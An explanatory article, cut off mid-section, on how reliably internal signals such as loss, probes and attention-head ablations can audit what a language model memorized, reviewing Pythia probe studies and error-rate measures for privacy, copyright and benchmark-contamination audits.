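# How reliable are internal signals for auditing what a model memorized?

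## What an audit of memorized text asks, and what it can measure

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, called the training data, by gradually adjusting numbers in the program, called weights, until it predicts each next word well. Most of what the weights store is general, such as grammar, facts and writing styles, but they also store some particular training texts, which researchers call memorization. Given the right opening words, many models reproduce a passage from their training data word for word, occasionally for pages.

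People care about what a model memorized for different reasons. A developer may have collected a web page containing someone's address or medical history. Authors and publishers object to copies of their books. A model that has stored the questions and answers of a benchmark, a standard test of ability, will get a score that overstates what it can do. An audit is meant to establish whether a model holds a given text. The usual method is to prompt the model and read its output. Another is to record the numbers the model computes while processing the text, on the hypothesis that a memorized passage leaves a recognizable trace in them. How reliable these traces are depends a good deal on what the audit is supposed to establish, and people mean at least four different things when they say a text is "in" a model.

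### Activations, loss and probes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, with attention weights setting how much each earlier token contributes. Another operation transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model with fairy tales in its training data will probably rank "time" highest. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

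Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a text. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training, they differ for every text. A 100-token passage in a 36-layer model produces 3,600 activation vectors, one for each token at each layer. An internal signal is any measurement of the activations or the attention weights.

Loss is a cruder quantity, which needs only the probabilities at the end. For a text of $\ell$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_\ell$ it is

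$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

the average surprise, so to speak, at each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.99 it is 0.01. Training consists of lowering the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss on some passage hints that the model has memorized it. But it is no more than a hint, because a passage of clichés also has a low loss in any good model, memorized or not. Telling stored text from merely predictable text is most of the difficulty.

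A probe is meant to extract more information from the activations than that one number. The auditor collects texts with known labels, say 1,000 passages that the model has memorized and 1,000 that it has not, runs each through the model, and saves the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token. The auditor then fits a small classifier, typically logistic regression, which computes a score $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ holds one coefficient for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the memorized passages score high and the others low, while the language model stays unchanged. The auditor then tests the classifier on passages that were not used for fitting.

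A probe trained to separate memorized passages from other text will use any difference between the two sets, whether or not it relates to memorization. If the memorized passages are scripture and software licences and the rest are forum posts, the probe can score well by recognizing genre. The comparison texts should therefore match the memorized ones in kind, style and period. A less obvious weakness is the labels, which usually come from prompting the model and checking whether it recites the passage. A passage that the model stores but does not readily recite is then labelled "not memorized", and the probe learns from that wrong label.

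### Four claims about one text

An auditor who says that a model contains a certain page could mean any of four things, none of which settles the others. Membership means that the page was in the training data, and memorization means that the weights store its wording. Extractability means that someone with the right prompt could get the wording out, and delivery means that people who use the product actually receive it. Cooper and Grimmelmann carefully distinguish the model from its output, arguing that memorization happens in training and that a recited passage is a symptom of it.

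A text can be in the training data and leave almost no trace in the model. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models on a corpus with biographies, book passages and test questions inserted at random, each between 0 and 256 times. When a biography appeared only once among 500 billion tokens, comparing losses distinguished it from a biography they had left out only slightly better than chance. They also trained smaller models with the insertions confined to one part of training. When that part was the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of the inserted texts, even the repeated ones. A whole book can also leave almost no trace. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) examined the novel *Killer Instinct*, which Meta had in the training data of its Llama 3.1 70B model. Only one of the book's many overlapping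 50-token stretches got a higher probability than anything in a newer book by the same author.

In the reverse case, a model completes a famous quotation, such as Wayne Gretzky's line about the shots you don't take. It has very likely memorized the line from many copies, so the completion is no evidence that a particular coaching blog was among them. Cooper and colleagues had to remove such quotations from one of their controls, the novel *Sunrise on the Reaping*. Llama 3.1 cannot have memorized the novel, which came out after its training cutoff, but the novel repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven". They count a text as a member if a near-duplicate of it was in the training data, which is reasonable for measuring a model but of little use to a website owner who wants to know whether the copy came from her site. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*,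 reports that almost everything his group extracted from ChatGPT was boilerplate found in many places online.

A model can memorize text that an auditor could not practically extract. By Cooper and colleagues' measure, Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book would come out verbatim, with 95 percent probability, within 100,000 attempts. The weakest passages above the threshold for memorization have a probability of about $10^{-21}$. An auditor would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to see one of them, which at a thousand attempts a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a small probability is still evidence of storage because no comparable 50-token stretch in the matched control scored higher. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on how well the control is matched.

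Delivery is a fact about a product and its users. Companies wrap their models in filters, so a service may withhold a text that its model has memorized, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, a summary of a 2025 ruling on Anthropic's use of books for training, the plaintiffs, who were authors, did not allege that any output infringed their works, and Anthropic ran software to keep infringing material from users. The evidence for delivery is a record of what the service sent to users, and the model's activations have no bearing on it. In January 2026, the district judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI upheld an order for a full sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs (National Law Review, 2026). Two months later, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce 88 million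 more from before it installed a filter against recited text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### What each use needs

An audit for personal data usually has to test memorization and extractability in the worst case, because a single leak does the damage. Carlini's papers, for example, look for any adversarial prompt that extracts a phone number. The audit should test individual details rather than whole pages, because Wei and colleagues found that a model could store one fact from a biography and not another. When the smaller, 100-billion-token corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, their larger model supplied missing details almost without error to an attacker who already had the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name. Models trained on paraphrases also revealed the details, so a search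 for verbatim text would miss some leaks. Membership itself is sometimes sensitive. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, mention an institution that trains a model on its members' data, where learning that a person's record was used reveals something about that person.

In copyright, what an audit must establish depends on the complaint. An objection to copying books for training requires evidence of membership. An objection that the model is itself an unlawful copy requires evidence of memorization, and probably more, because Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy in the weights only where the work is easy to extract. An objection to outputs requires at least evidence of extractability, and a claim for damage done by actual outputs requires evidence of delivery. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization,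 extraction, and copyright*, adds that even a successful extraction does not show that the output could replace the book in the market.

For benchmark questions, membership in the training data is enough to make a score suspect, even if nobody extracts any text. Showing that the score is wrong also requires evidence that the model memorized the answers. Inserting a single copy of the questions into the training data raised accuracy on three of Wei and colleagues' benchmarks. But on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, models did worse on inserted questions than on new ones when the test format differed from the training format.

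### What an auditor can see

An auditor who sees only a model's output can prompt the model, sample from it and compare the results with existing text. A match proves that the text can be extracted, provided the match is long enough and the prompt did not supply the text. Failing to find a match is only weak evidence that the model did not memorize the text. Carlini's group found 600 memorized passages in GPT-2, an early model, among the 1,800 candidates they had time to check by hand. The 600 is therefore not the total number of passages GPT-2 memorized, although people have since cited it that way.

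An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate the exact probability of a suspected passage without waiting for the model to generate it. The auditor feeds in the passage and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The same probabilities also give the loss. Cooper and colleagues used this method to detect stretches of *The Da Vinci Code* that no practical amount of sampling would produce.

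White-box access, which a probe requires, adds the model's weights and activations. Anyone can get this access for a model with published weights, such as Llama, but for other models the auditor needs the developer's cooperation or an order compelling access. Even then, the auditor can't simply look up a memorized text. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build a model typically cannot point to where it stores a given text. An auditor can use a probe's score to infer memorization from activations, but not to reconstruct the text.

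Finally, an auditor may have the training data itself. Wu and Cao include it in their definition of white-box access and note that anyone who has it doesn't need to infer membership. Access to the data is better kept separate from access to the weights, because Meta publishes Llama's weights but not its training data, and because searching the data settles only membership. An auditor who finds *Killer Instinct* in the corpus still has to find out whether the model retains any of it. Internal signals might help with that, and also when the auditor has the weights but no corpus to search.

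### Counting the errors

A loss test or a probe gives each text a score, and the auditor flags every text above some threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of memorized texts above the threshold, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unmemorized texts above it. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random memorized text scores higher than a random unmemorized one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here are invented scores for fifteen texts.

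| Texts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five memorized | 0.92, 0.88, 0.85, 0.81, 0.74 |
| Ten not memorized | 0.96, 0.70, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.33, 0.27, 0.19, 0.10 |

There are 50 ways to pair a memorized text with an unmemorized one, and the memorized text scores higher in 45 of them. The AUC is therefore 0.90, which most people would call good. With the threshold at 0.72, the TPR is 100 percent and the FPR is 10 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.83 to reduce false accusations lowers the TPR to 60 percent but leaves the FPR at 10 percent, because the highest score belongs to an unmemorized text (perhaps a standard legal notice). Any threshold high enough to exclude that text would also exclude every memorized text.

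An FPR of 10 percent can also make most flags false when memorized passages are rare. If the model has memorized 100 of 10,000 passages, a detector using the lower threshold flags all 100, along with 990 of the other 9,900, so about nine in ten flags are false. At an FPR of 0.1 percent, there would be around ten false flags, and even a detector that missed half the memorized passages would be right five times out of six. The strength of a flag as evidence therefore depends on how common memorized passages are among those tested, which the AUC does not measure.

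The AUC of real detectors can range from near chance to 1.0. For Wei and colleagues' biographies in the 500-billion-token corpus, the loss test had an AUC of 0.54 at one copy, 0.65 at four, 0.90 at sixteen and 1.0 at sixty-four. A single accuracy figure for such a test would mostly reflect how often the chosen texts occurred in the data.

The FPR matters just as much when the evidence is recited text. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54 percent of passages from its training data. The false positive rate, estimated from articles dated after the training cutoff, was 1.84 percent. When the model had to produce 50 tokens exactly, the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, to claim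 extraction, and Cooper explains that they consider a false claim of memorization far worse than a missed one. On that view, the most relevant measure is the TPR at a very low FPR. Measuring it requires texts that the model cannot have memorized. For a production model with secret training data, outsiders can use books published after the training cutoff, as Cooper suggests, but such books may quote older material, and they may differ from the texts under test in ways that shift the scores.

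## A probe that recognizes recited text in Pythia 1B

In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) made an early and unusually strong claim for internal signals, reporting a probe of Pythia 1B that tells memorized tokens from unmemorized ones with 99.9 percent accuracy. Pythia 1B has about a billion weights in 16 layers, numbered 0 to 15. Researchers often study memorization in the Pythia models because their training data, the Pile, is public.

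### Building the probe

Slonski tested Pythia 1B on texts that a model is likely to have memorized, such as famous speeches, Bible passages, software licences and nursery rhymes, and kept 100 whose words it predicted correctly with very high confidence. Slonski then paired each one with a text of similar style and length that the model had not memorized, such as an obscure speech for a famous one, and labelled the tokens by hand. If the model had memorized only part of a sample, only that part counted as memorized. If a word consisted of several tokens, only the last one counted, because the model completes a half-finished word by other means. Each sample was capped at 100 tokens so that long texts like the U.S. Constitution would not dominate. The final dataset had 10,000 labelled tokens, half of them memorized.

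The next step was to find neurons that behave differently on the two halves. A neuron, in this usage, is one position in an activation vector. For every neuron, Slonski computed Cohen's $d$, the distance between the two group averages in units of their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{m_{\text{mem}} - m_{\text{other}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{mem}}^2 + s_{\text{other}}^2\right)}}$$

Here $m$ is a group's mean activation and $s$ its standard deviation. The two spreads count equally because the groups are the same size. Many neurons had a $d$ above 1, which Slonski took as an effective separation. The neurons that separated the groups best were in the MLPs, the parts of the layers outside attention. With a suitable threshold, a single MLP neuron in layer 10 classified the labelled tokens with 99 percent accuracy.

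Ten thousand tokens are few for training a probe, so Slonski used neuron 1857 in the MLP of layer 10 to label more. Slonski chose it after tests to exclude neurons that respond to any confident prediction, such as when the model copies a phrase from earlier in the prompt. The model then processed about 400 million tokens of SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text. If the neuron stayed on the memorized side of its threshold for at least ten tokens in a row, those tokens were labeled memorized. If it stayed on the other side for at least ten, they were labeled unmemorized. The probes trained on a million tokens of each class, and their accuracy was already very high at layer 3 and reached 99.9 percent in later layers.

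### What the 99.9 percent measures

The test tokens came from the same collection as the training tokens and were labeled by the same neuron, so the figure measures how often the probe agrees with neuron 1857. That neuron was chosen because it agreed with the hand labels, which were based on the model's own confidence. Slonski never searched the Pile for the passages, and SlimPajama is a different collection. The label therefore doesn't establish whether an arbitrary web page was in the Pile, though the Gettysburg Address surely was. The ten-token rule also makes the test easier than an audit would be, because it excludes passages where the neuron's signal wavers.

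Slonski also concedes that the probe might have learned genre, since the memorized tokens came largely from books, speeches, licences and disclaimers, while the others came from anywhere. Slonski therefore tested it on a balanced set, with memorized and unmemorized samples of the same kinds of text, and accuracy stayed near 100 percent. This addresses the worry about genre well, but the labels still aren't independent, because "memorized" in the balanced set again means that the model was confident. Slonski also doesn't describe these samples as separate from the ones used to identify the neuron.

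Confidence can be a poor guide to what training on a text has done. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compared Pythia models whose training did or did not include particular sequences, which let them measure how much inclusion raised the probability of each token. They predicted these gains with a score that compares two probabilities for the same token in the same context, one from the model under test and one from a less exposed reference model:

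$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P_{\text{tested}}}{P_{\text{reference}}}$$

Scores from a pair of 2.8-billion-weight models predicted the gains in a 6.9-billion-weight model with an AUC of 0.95. The tested model's confidence had an AUC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. In a sentence giving Alice's phone number, any decent model predicts "is" after "phone number" with high confidence, but only a model trained on the number predicts the digits that confidently. The objection is stronger against ten-token snippets of web text than against Slonski's original samples, because high confidence throughout a long speech is hard to explain without memorization.

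Some evidence suggests that the probe detects more than the model's confidence. When Slonski put a period after every word of a memorized text, the model became much worse at predicting the next word, yet the probe still recognized the text as memorized. If the probe only estimated confidence, it should have failed too. With less frequent periods, the predictions got worse only near the periods. In the phrase "tears and blood", for example, the model was certain of "blood", but with a period before that word, it split the probability evenly between "blood" and "sweat".

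### Flagged sequences that the model predicts badly

While collecting labels, Slonski set aside sequences that counted as memorized but had an average loss above 2, which is unexpectedly high for memorized text, and read 1,000 of them. In 79.2 percent, a few badly predicted tokens interrupted otherwise familiar text. Calls to action, such as "Click here to", made up 10.6 percent and disclaimers 7.4 percent. The remaining 2.8 percent had no clear explanation.

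Slonski counts the first group as correct flags. They are typically web templates in which only a name and a few details change from page to page, and the model may well have memorized the template. But an auditor looking for personal data needs the name, which the model tends to predict incorrectly. The calls to action and disclaimers are short formulas that resemble memorized text, and Slonski counts them as errors. Neuron 1857, whose output was used to train the probe, had flagged them too, so the probe learned these errors from its training data. The percentages apply only to flags with a high loss, where mistakes are likely to be concentrated, so they don't give a false positive rate for the probe as a whole.

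As a remedy, Slonski trained another probe with graded labels. Unmemorized tokens kept the label 0, while a token that the neuron considered memorized got

$$\text{label} = \left(1 - \frac{\min(\text{loss},\,2)}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is 1 for a perfectly predicted token, 0.25 at a loss of 1, and 0 at a loss of 2 or more. The average score of the wrongly flagged tokens fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while that of the correctly flagged ones fell only from 0.94 to 0.82. That is a real improvement, although an average doesn't tell how many wrong flags would survive a given threshold. It also gives up part of the original claim. The attraction of activations was that they might reveal memorization where the loss misleads, and the new labels have the loss built in.

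### The same speech in different contexts

A text's score also depends on what comes before it. Slonski measured this on the first 20 usable tokens of speeches, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Speech and context | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmemorized speech alone | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| After "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| After five unmemorized speeches | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| After five memorized speeches | 52.0 | 25.1 |
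| Memorized speech alone | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| After five versions of it rewritten with synonyms | 50.4 | 47.2 |
| After five exact copies of it | 37.6 | 40.8 |

Placing five famous speeches before an obscure one raised the obscure speech's probe score at layer 9 from 0.2 to 52. The model's predictions hardly changed, so it had not memorized the obscure speech. The score typically dropped to 0 after the first 20 tokens, so an auditor could ignore the opening of a long passage. However, a phone number or street address may be too short to leave anything to check after the opening.

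The lower rows show the opposite error, in which the probe gives memorized text a low score. The model's weights, and therefore what they store, are the same in every row, but the score of a memorized speech fell by about half or more when copies or paraphrases preceded it. Slonski attributes this to the model's tendency to copy from the prompt rather than recite from memory. Consistent with that, the score of a second probe, trained to detect repetition, rose as the first probe's score fell. Also rewriting the target speech with synonyms lowered its score at layer 15 to 4.2. The model's loss on that speech was then 1.26, compared with 1.7 on unmemorized speeches given the same treatment, so the model still stored some information about the text that the probe missed.

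### Whether recitation has a place of its own

If one part of the network were responsible for recitation and nothing else, an auditor could monitor that part, and the context effects might matter less. Slonski explored this by subtracting the probe's direction from the activations while the model ran. He searched many layers for subtraction strengths that would raise the loss on memorized text to the level of unmemorized text while leaving other text alone, and found them. In Martin Luther King's speech, the model's preferred continuation of "live in a" changed from "nation" to "house", at 22 percent, and "place", at 11 percent. Because the search was for this outcome, its success shows that the directions can be used to stop recitation, but not that they serve no other purpose. Not every probe finds such a direction. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) removed their probe's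 direction from a smaller Pythia model, which continued to recite.

Other researchers have looked for where memorization happens by switching off attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention weights. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, gave every head an on-off switch and trained the switches to turn off as many heads as possible without raising the loss on a benchmark. With Wikipedia text as the benchmark, this turned off 396 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia 2.8B and slightly improved its predictions on that text. Given the first 32 tokens, the intact model could complete the next 32 exactly for all 20,000 memorized test sequences, while the pruned model could do so for 2,875. With a different benchmark, the method turned off 249 heads, and the model could still complete 6,995 sequences. Across three models,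 two benchmarks and several prompt lengths, pruning reduced the number of sequences completed exactly by 44 to 94 percent.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorization is spread across the attention heads, because removing different sets of heads suppresses it. They may be right, but two different sets can share a few crucial heads, and they do not report the overlap. Their random baseline is more informative. With 396 heads turned off at random, the model still recited 4,326 sequences, not many more than after careful pruning, but it became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Exact recitation is easy to break. A damaged model that still got each token right 95 percent of the time, independently, would complete 32 in a row only about one time in five. A steep fall in the count could therefore come from modest damage anywhere in the network.

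In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) replaced one attention head at a time in 20 models and ranked the heads by their effect on recitation. In Pythia 1B, the most important fifth of heads for one kind of text overlapped with those for another kind by 46 percent on average, compared with 11 percent by chance. Two of the model's 128 heads were important for every kind. In Pythia 12B, the average overlap was only 15 percent, and no head was important for every kind. Important heads were distributed across layers similarly within a model family but differently between families. An auditor who has located recitation in Pythia 1B would therefore have to repeat the search in another developer's model.

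The most precise result for Pythia 1B comes from Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They took 64 memorized sequences, half of them frequent in the training data and half rare, and disabled the model's attention heads one at a time. Without the first head of the first layer, the model could complete only five of the 32 frequent sequences and one of the 32 rare ones, while its loss on unmemorized text rose by about 0.25. This is good evidence that Pythia 1B needs that head to recite memorized text, though the head may not store any of the text itself. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more weights.

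The head is also ten layers before neuron 1857. Eichin and colleagues found that most of the learning behind memorization happens in the lower layers, especially their MLPs. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied starting a recitation and continuing it as separate tasks. In a model with 125 million weights, they found small sets of connections for each task, at most 5 percent of the total. Only the sets that could start a recitation could do both. If Pythia 1B works similarly, the probe may be detecting a late effect of a process that begins much earlier.

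### Frequent and rare sequences

Nearly all of Slonski's memorized samples are texts that appear many times on the web. Much of what an auditor worries about is rare, so it matters whether a model reproduces rare and common text in the same way. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) drew the distinction that later work uses. It counts a memorized sequence as recited if the training data contains at least six copies, and as recollected if there are fewer. It puts predictable patterns, such as numbered lists, in a separate class, because a model can reconstruct them without having seen them. Most memorized sequences in the Pythia models were recited, but the recollected share grew with model size, from 4.49 percent at 70 million weights to 11.34 percent at 12 billion.

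Some of these rare sequences may only appear to be memorized. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, examined the infrequent sequences that Pythia 6.9B seemed to have memorized. Of these, 54 percent were templates, 21 percent were variants of other texts, and the rest followed repeating or otherwise common patterns. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on the sequence could already produce it. They also inserted new texts into the training data, each only once. The model did best with 128 sequences per training step, and even then it reproduced only about 12 tokens of such a text. Pythia's original training used 1,024 sequences per step, which weakens the effect of any single one.

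Eichin and colleagues nevertheless found a difference in how the two kinds survive training. They filtered out code and repetitive text and compared 32 recited and 32 recollected sequences with equally frequent and equally rare ones that the model had not memorized. For each, they estimated how an update to the weights, $u$, changes the loss on a sequence:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\|\Phi\|\,\|u\|\cos(\Phi, u)$$

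The vector $\Phi$ describes how the sequence's loss responds to each weight, and training subtracts $u$ from the weights. A positive cosine between the two means the update helps the model predict the sequence, and a negative one means it promotes forgetting. For updates from the sequence itself, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, around 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other training data promoted forgetting of the recited sequences for most of training but had almost no effect on the recollected ones. On this account, the model needs to see many copies of a licence because it keeps forgetting the text, while a few rare texts happen to be stored where later training does not disturb them. The evidence comes from small samples, and the updates were simulated because Pythia's developers did not release everything needed to reproduce the real ones.

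Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, found no such division in the attention weights of the larger Pythia models. They trained image-recognition networks to sort maps of the attention weights into categories and compared 54 ways of defining those categories. With recited, reconstructed, recollected and unmemorized text as the four classes, the worst-recognized class had an F1 score of 64.7 percent (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms). The lowest score rose to 89.0 percent with three classes: unmemorized text, text that the model could largely guess from the prompt, and everything else it had memorized. The advantage remained after they corrected for three classes being easier to tell apart than four. Guessing showed up mainly in the lower layers and recall in the last ones.

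The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Eichin and colleagues measured how training writes and erases a text, while Dentan and colleagues measured how attention behaves when the model retrieves it. Retrieval could work the same way for both kinds of text even if their training histories differ. Removing a single head in Pythia 1B disrupted both kinds, which suggests that it does. But Dentan and colleagues merged all the heads of a layer into one map, which could hide differences between individual heads. Slonski's probe might therefore work on rare text, but the published tests don't include any.

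### What the probe detects

The results best fit the idea that the probe detects a state in which Pythia 1B treats the current text as something to recite. Familiar wording normally produces this state, which is why the probe does so well on speeches and licences. A run of famous speeches can also produce it briefly, even when the model has no stored text to follow. If the model has stored a text, a copy of it in the prompt can suppress the state. Slonski allows for something similar in the paper's limitations, writing that the mechanism behind the probe "might encompass more than just memorization or repetition".

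A high score sustained over a long passage, with no misleading text before it, is therefore decent evidence that Pythia 1B has memorized the passage or a close variant. A low score is weak evidence that it hasn't, particularly if the text is rare or reworded. The score doesn't identify a source document, and connecting it to the training data would require labels taken from the Pile itself, as in the membership probes other researchers have built.

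## A probe tested on texts it has not seen, used to check deletion

Slonski trained and tested the Pythia 1B probe on tokens from one collection, labeled using one neuron. Rupa and Andy used a harder test, fitting a probe on several memorized texts and checking whether it identified another memorized text that was held out of the fitting. If it does, the activations must contain something that memorized texts share beyond their individual wording.

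The probe is used to check deletion. A developer may have to remove a text from a finished model, for example because European law sometimes gives people the right to have their personal data erased. Retraining the model without the text is expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights until the model stops reproducing it. Developers usually test this by prompting the model with the text's opening words, but a model could pass that test and still encode the text in its activations.

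### Holding out one text at a time

Pythia-70M, one of the models in the study, has 70 million weights in six layers and reproduces the opening of the MIT license, a common software license, almost word for word. For each memorized text, Rupa and Andy wrote a control of similar length and style by replacing distinctive terms. The control for the MIT license changes the opening "Permission is hereby granted" to "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A text counted as memorized in Pythia-70M if its tokens had an average log-probability above −2, and a control had to average below −3.

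A probe that only has to separate one license from its control always succeeds, because it can simply learn the words. The leave-one-out protocol takes that shortcut away:

1. Place each of 24 neutral openings before every memorized text and every control, so that each yields 24 slightly different inputs.
2. Run the inputs through the model and save the last token's activation vector after each layer.
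3. Set aside one memorized text with its control, and fit a logistic regression on all the other pairs, separately at each depth.
4. Classify the 48 inputs from the pair that was set aside, repeat this for every pair, and average the accuracies.

With seven pairs, this gives 336 classifications at each depth, but they provide much less evidence than 336 independent ones would. All 24 versions of a text end in the same words, so the probe tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. When Rupa and Andy simulated a useless probe on seven pairs, its accuracy varied as much as the share of heads in seven coin flips, differing from 0.5 by about 0.16 on average.

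### Subtracting the difference between paraphrases

The protocol has two nulls, which are versions of the test in which memorization can't help. For the shuffled-label null, Rupa and Andy assign the training labels at random, which should bring the accuracy to about 0.5. The pure-distinguishability null is more demanding. It needs a second paraphrase of every text (the one for the MIT license begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently"), and the probe has to tell first paraphrases from second ones. The model has memorized neither, so any success must come from some other difference between the two sets. The memorization-specific gap at depth $d$ is

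$$g_d = \text{accuracy}_{\text{memorized vs. paraphrase}}(d) - \text{accuracy}_{\text{paraphrase vs. paraphrase}}(d).$$

Suppose a probe classifies 294 of the 336 inputs correctly, an accuracy of 0.875. Guessing would get 168 right, so memorization seems to account for the other 126. Now suppose the same procedure gets 252 right, or 0.75, when it compares two sets of unmemorized paraphrases (the paraphrase null). Differences in wording then account for 84 of the 126, or two thirds of the apparent effect, and the gap over the baseline shrinks from 0.375 to 0.125. These numbers are invented but not extreme, since the paraphrase null reached roughly 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B.

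| Model | Weights | Memorized texts | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 8 | +0.347 | +0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 7 | +0.191 | +0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2 billion | 5 | +0.297 | +0.471 |

The mean covers the activations after every layer and leaves out only the token vectors that enter the first layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap was positive for every held-out text, ranging from 0.095 to 0.250. In four Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion weights, tested on the same seven texts, it ranged from 0.274 to 0.334. Rupa and Andy put these figures five to eight standard deviations above the shuffled-label null. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because their standard deviation measures how much the shuffled readings vary across one model's layers, not how much the gap would vary with a different choice of texts.

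Results for Pythia-70M on two nearly identical sets of texts show how large that variation can be. The set of eight includes the standard first line of a Python script, and the set of seven leaves it out because its control was too predictable for the model. Dropping this one text moved the gap from 0.537 to 0.241 at depth six and from 0.430 to 0.643 at depth four. Memorization can't explain all of the 0.643 gap. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so the null must have been at 0.357 or lower, and at least 0.143 of the gap comes from the null falling below the chance level of 0.5. With seven texts, a drop of that size is ordinary noise. The averages over depths are steadier, and I would trust them more than the result at any single depth.

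The paraphrase null also does not test whether the probe detects unexpected wording rather than memorization. Either kind of probe would do well in the main comparison, which sets genuine, highly predictable text against altered text, and fail in the null, where both classes are altered text that the model predicts poorly. Ruling out the wording explanation would take natural texts that the model predicts equally well but has not memorized, a comparison that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also leave to future work.

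In a smaller control, Rupa and Andy ran the GPT-2 Medium probe on 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized. It flagged 14.9 percent of them at the depth with the largest gap. Legal style alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but the rate is too high for screening texts when few are memorized. In another, on Pythia-70M, they built twelve memorized and control continuations with the same opening and matched vocabulary. The probe's accuracy on held-out texts ranged from 0.590 to 0.727, far below its 0.992 on the original set.

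### Thirty texts from the Pile

All of these texts counted as memorized because the model assigned them high probability. For a larger set, Rupa and Andy sampled 4,000 documents from the Pile, the Pythia models' training data, and ranked them by how many tokens Pythia-70M predicted correctly given the true preceding text. They used the top thirty as the memorized set and two groups from the bottom, with the same mix of Pile sources, as controls. The model predicted 98 percent of the tokens correctly in the memorized set and 35 percent in the matched controls.

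The gap peaked at +0.413 at depth three, where the probe's accuracy was 0.965. When the labels were randomly shuffled 200 times, accuracy averaged 0.556, and accuracy with the real labels was 10.5 standard deviations higher. The gap stayed between 0.362 and 0.459 when any one text was left out. This is much better evidence that the signal is real and doesn't depend on a few texts.

This test is weaker evidence about what the signal is. The controls also come from the Pile, and the lookup confirms that both sets are in it, so membership can't explain the difference between them. The sets differ in how well the model predicts them. Of the 30 memorized documents, 28 are from GitHub, which is full of standard phrases that a model can often predict without having stored the particular file.

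### The untrained network

Rupa and Andy ran the protocol with the set of seven texts on an untrained Pythia-70M, which has random weights and so has memorized nothing. The mean gap was +0.188, compared with +0.323 after training, so nearly three fifths of the average effect appears without any memorization. Even random layers pass on information about which words are in the input, and the genuine texts evidently differ from their paraphrases in ways that carry over from one text to the next.

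Rupa and Andy reply that the gap appears at different depths in the two networks. In the untrained network, it peaked at 0.327 after the first layer and fell to −0.042 by the last. In the trained one, it peaked at depth four and was still 0.241 at depth six. The deep layers are therefore where to look for an effect of training, and Rupa and Andy base their later claims on those layers. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on single depths, where adding or dropping one text can double the gap.

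A single random network is also a thin comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to social scenes in a dead fish, sets out a fuller test. It repeats the analysis on $B$ networks with fresh random weights and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one}}{B + 1}.$$

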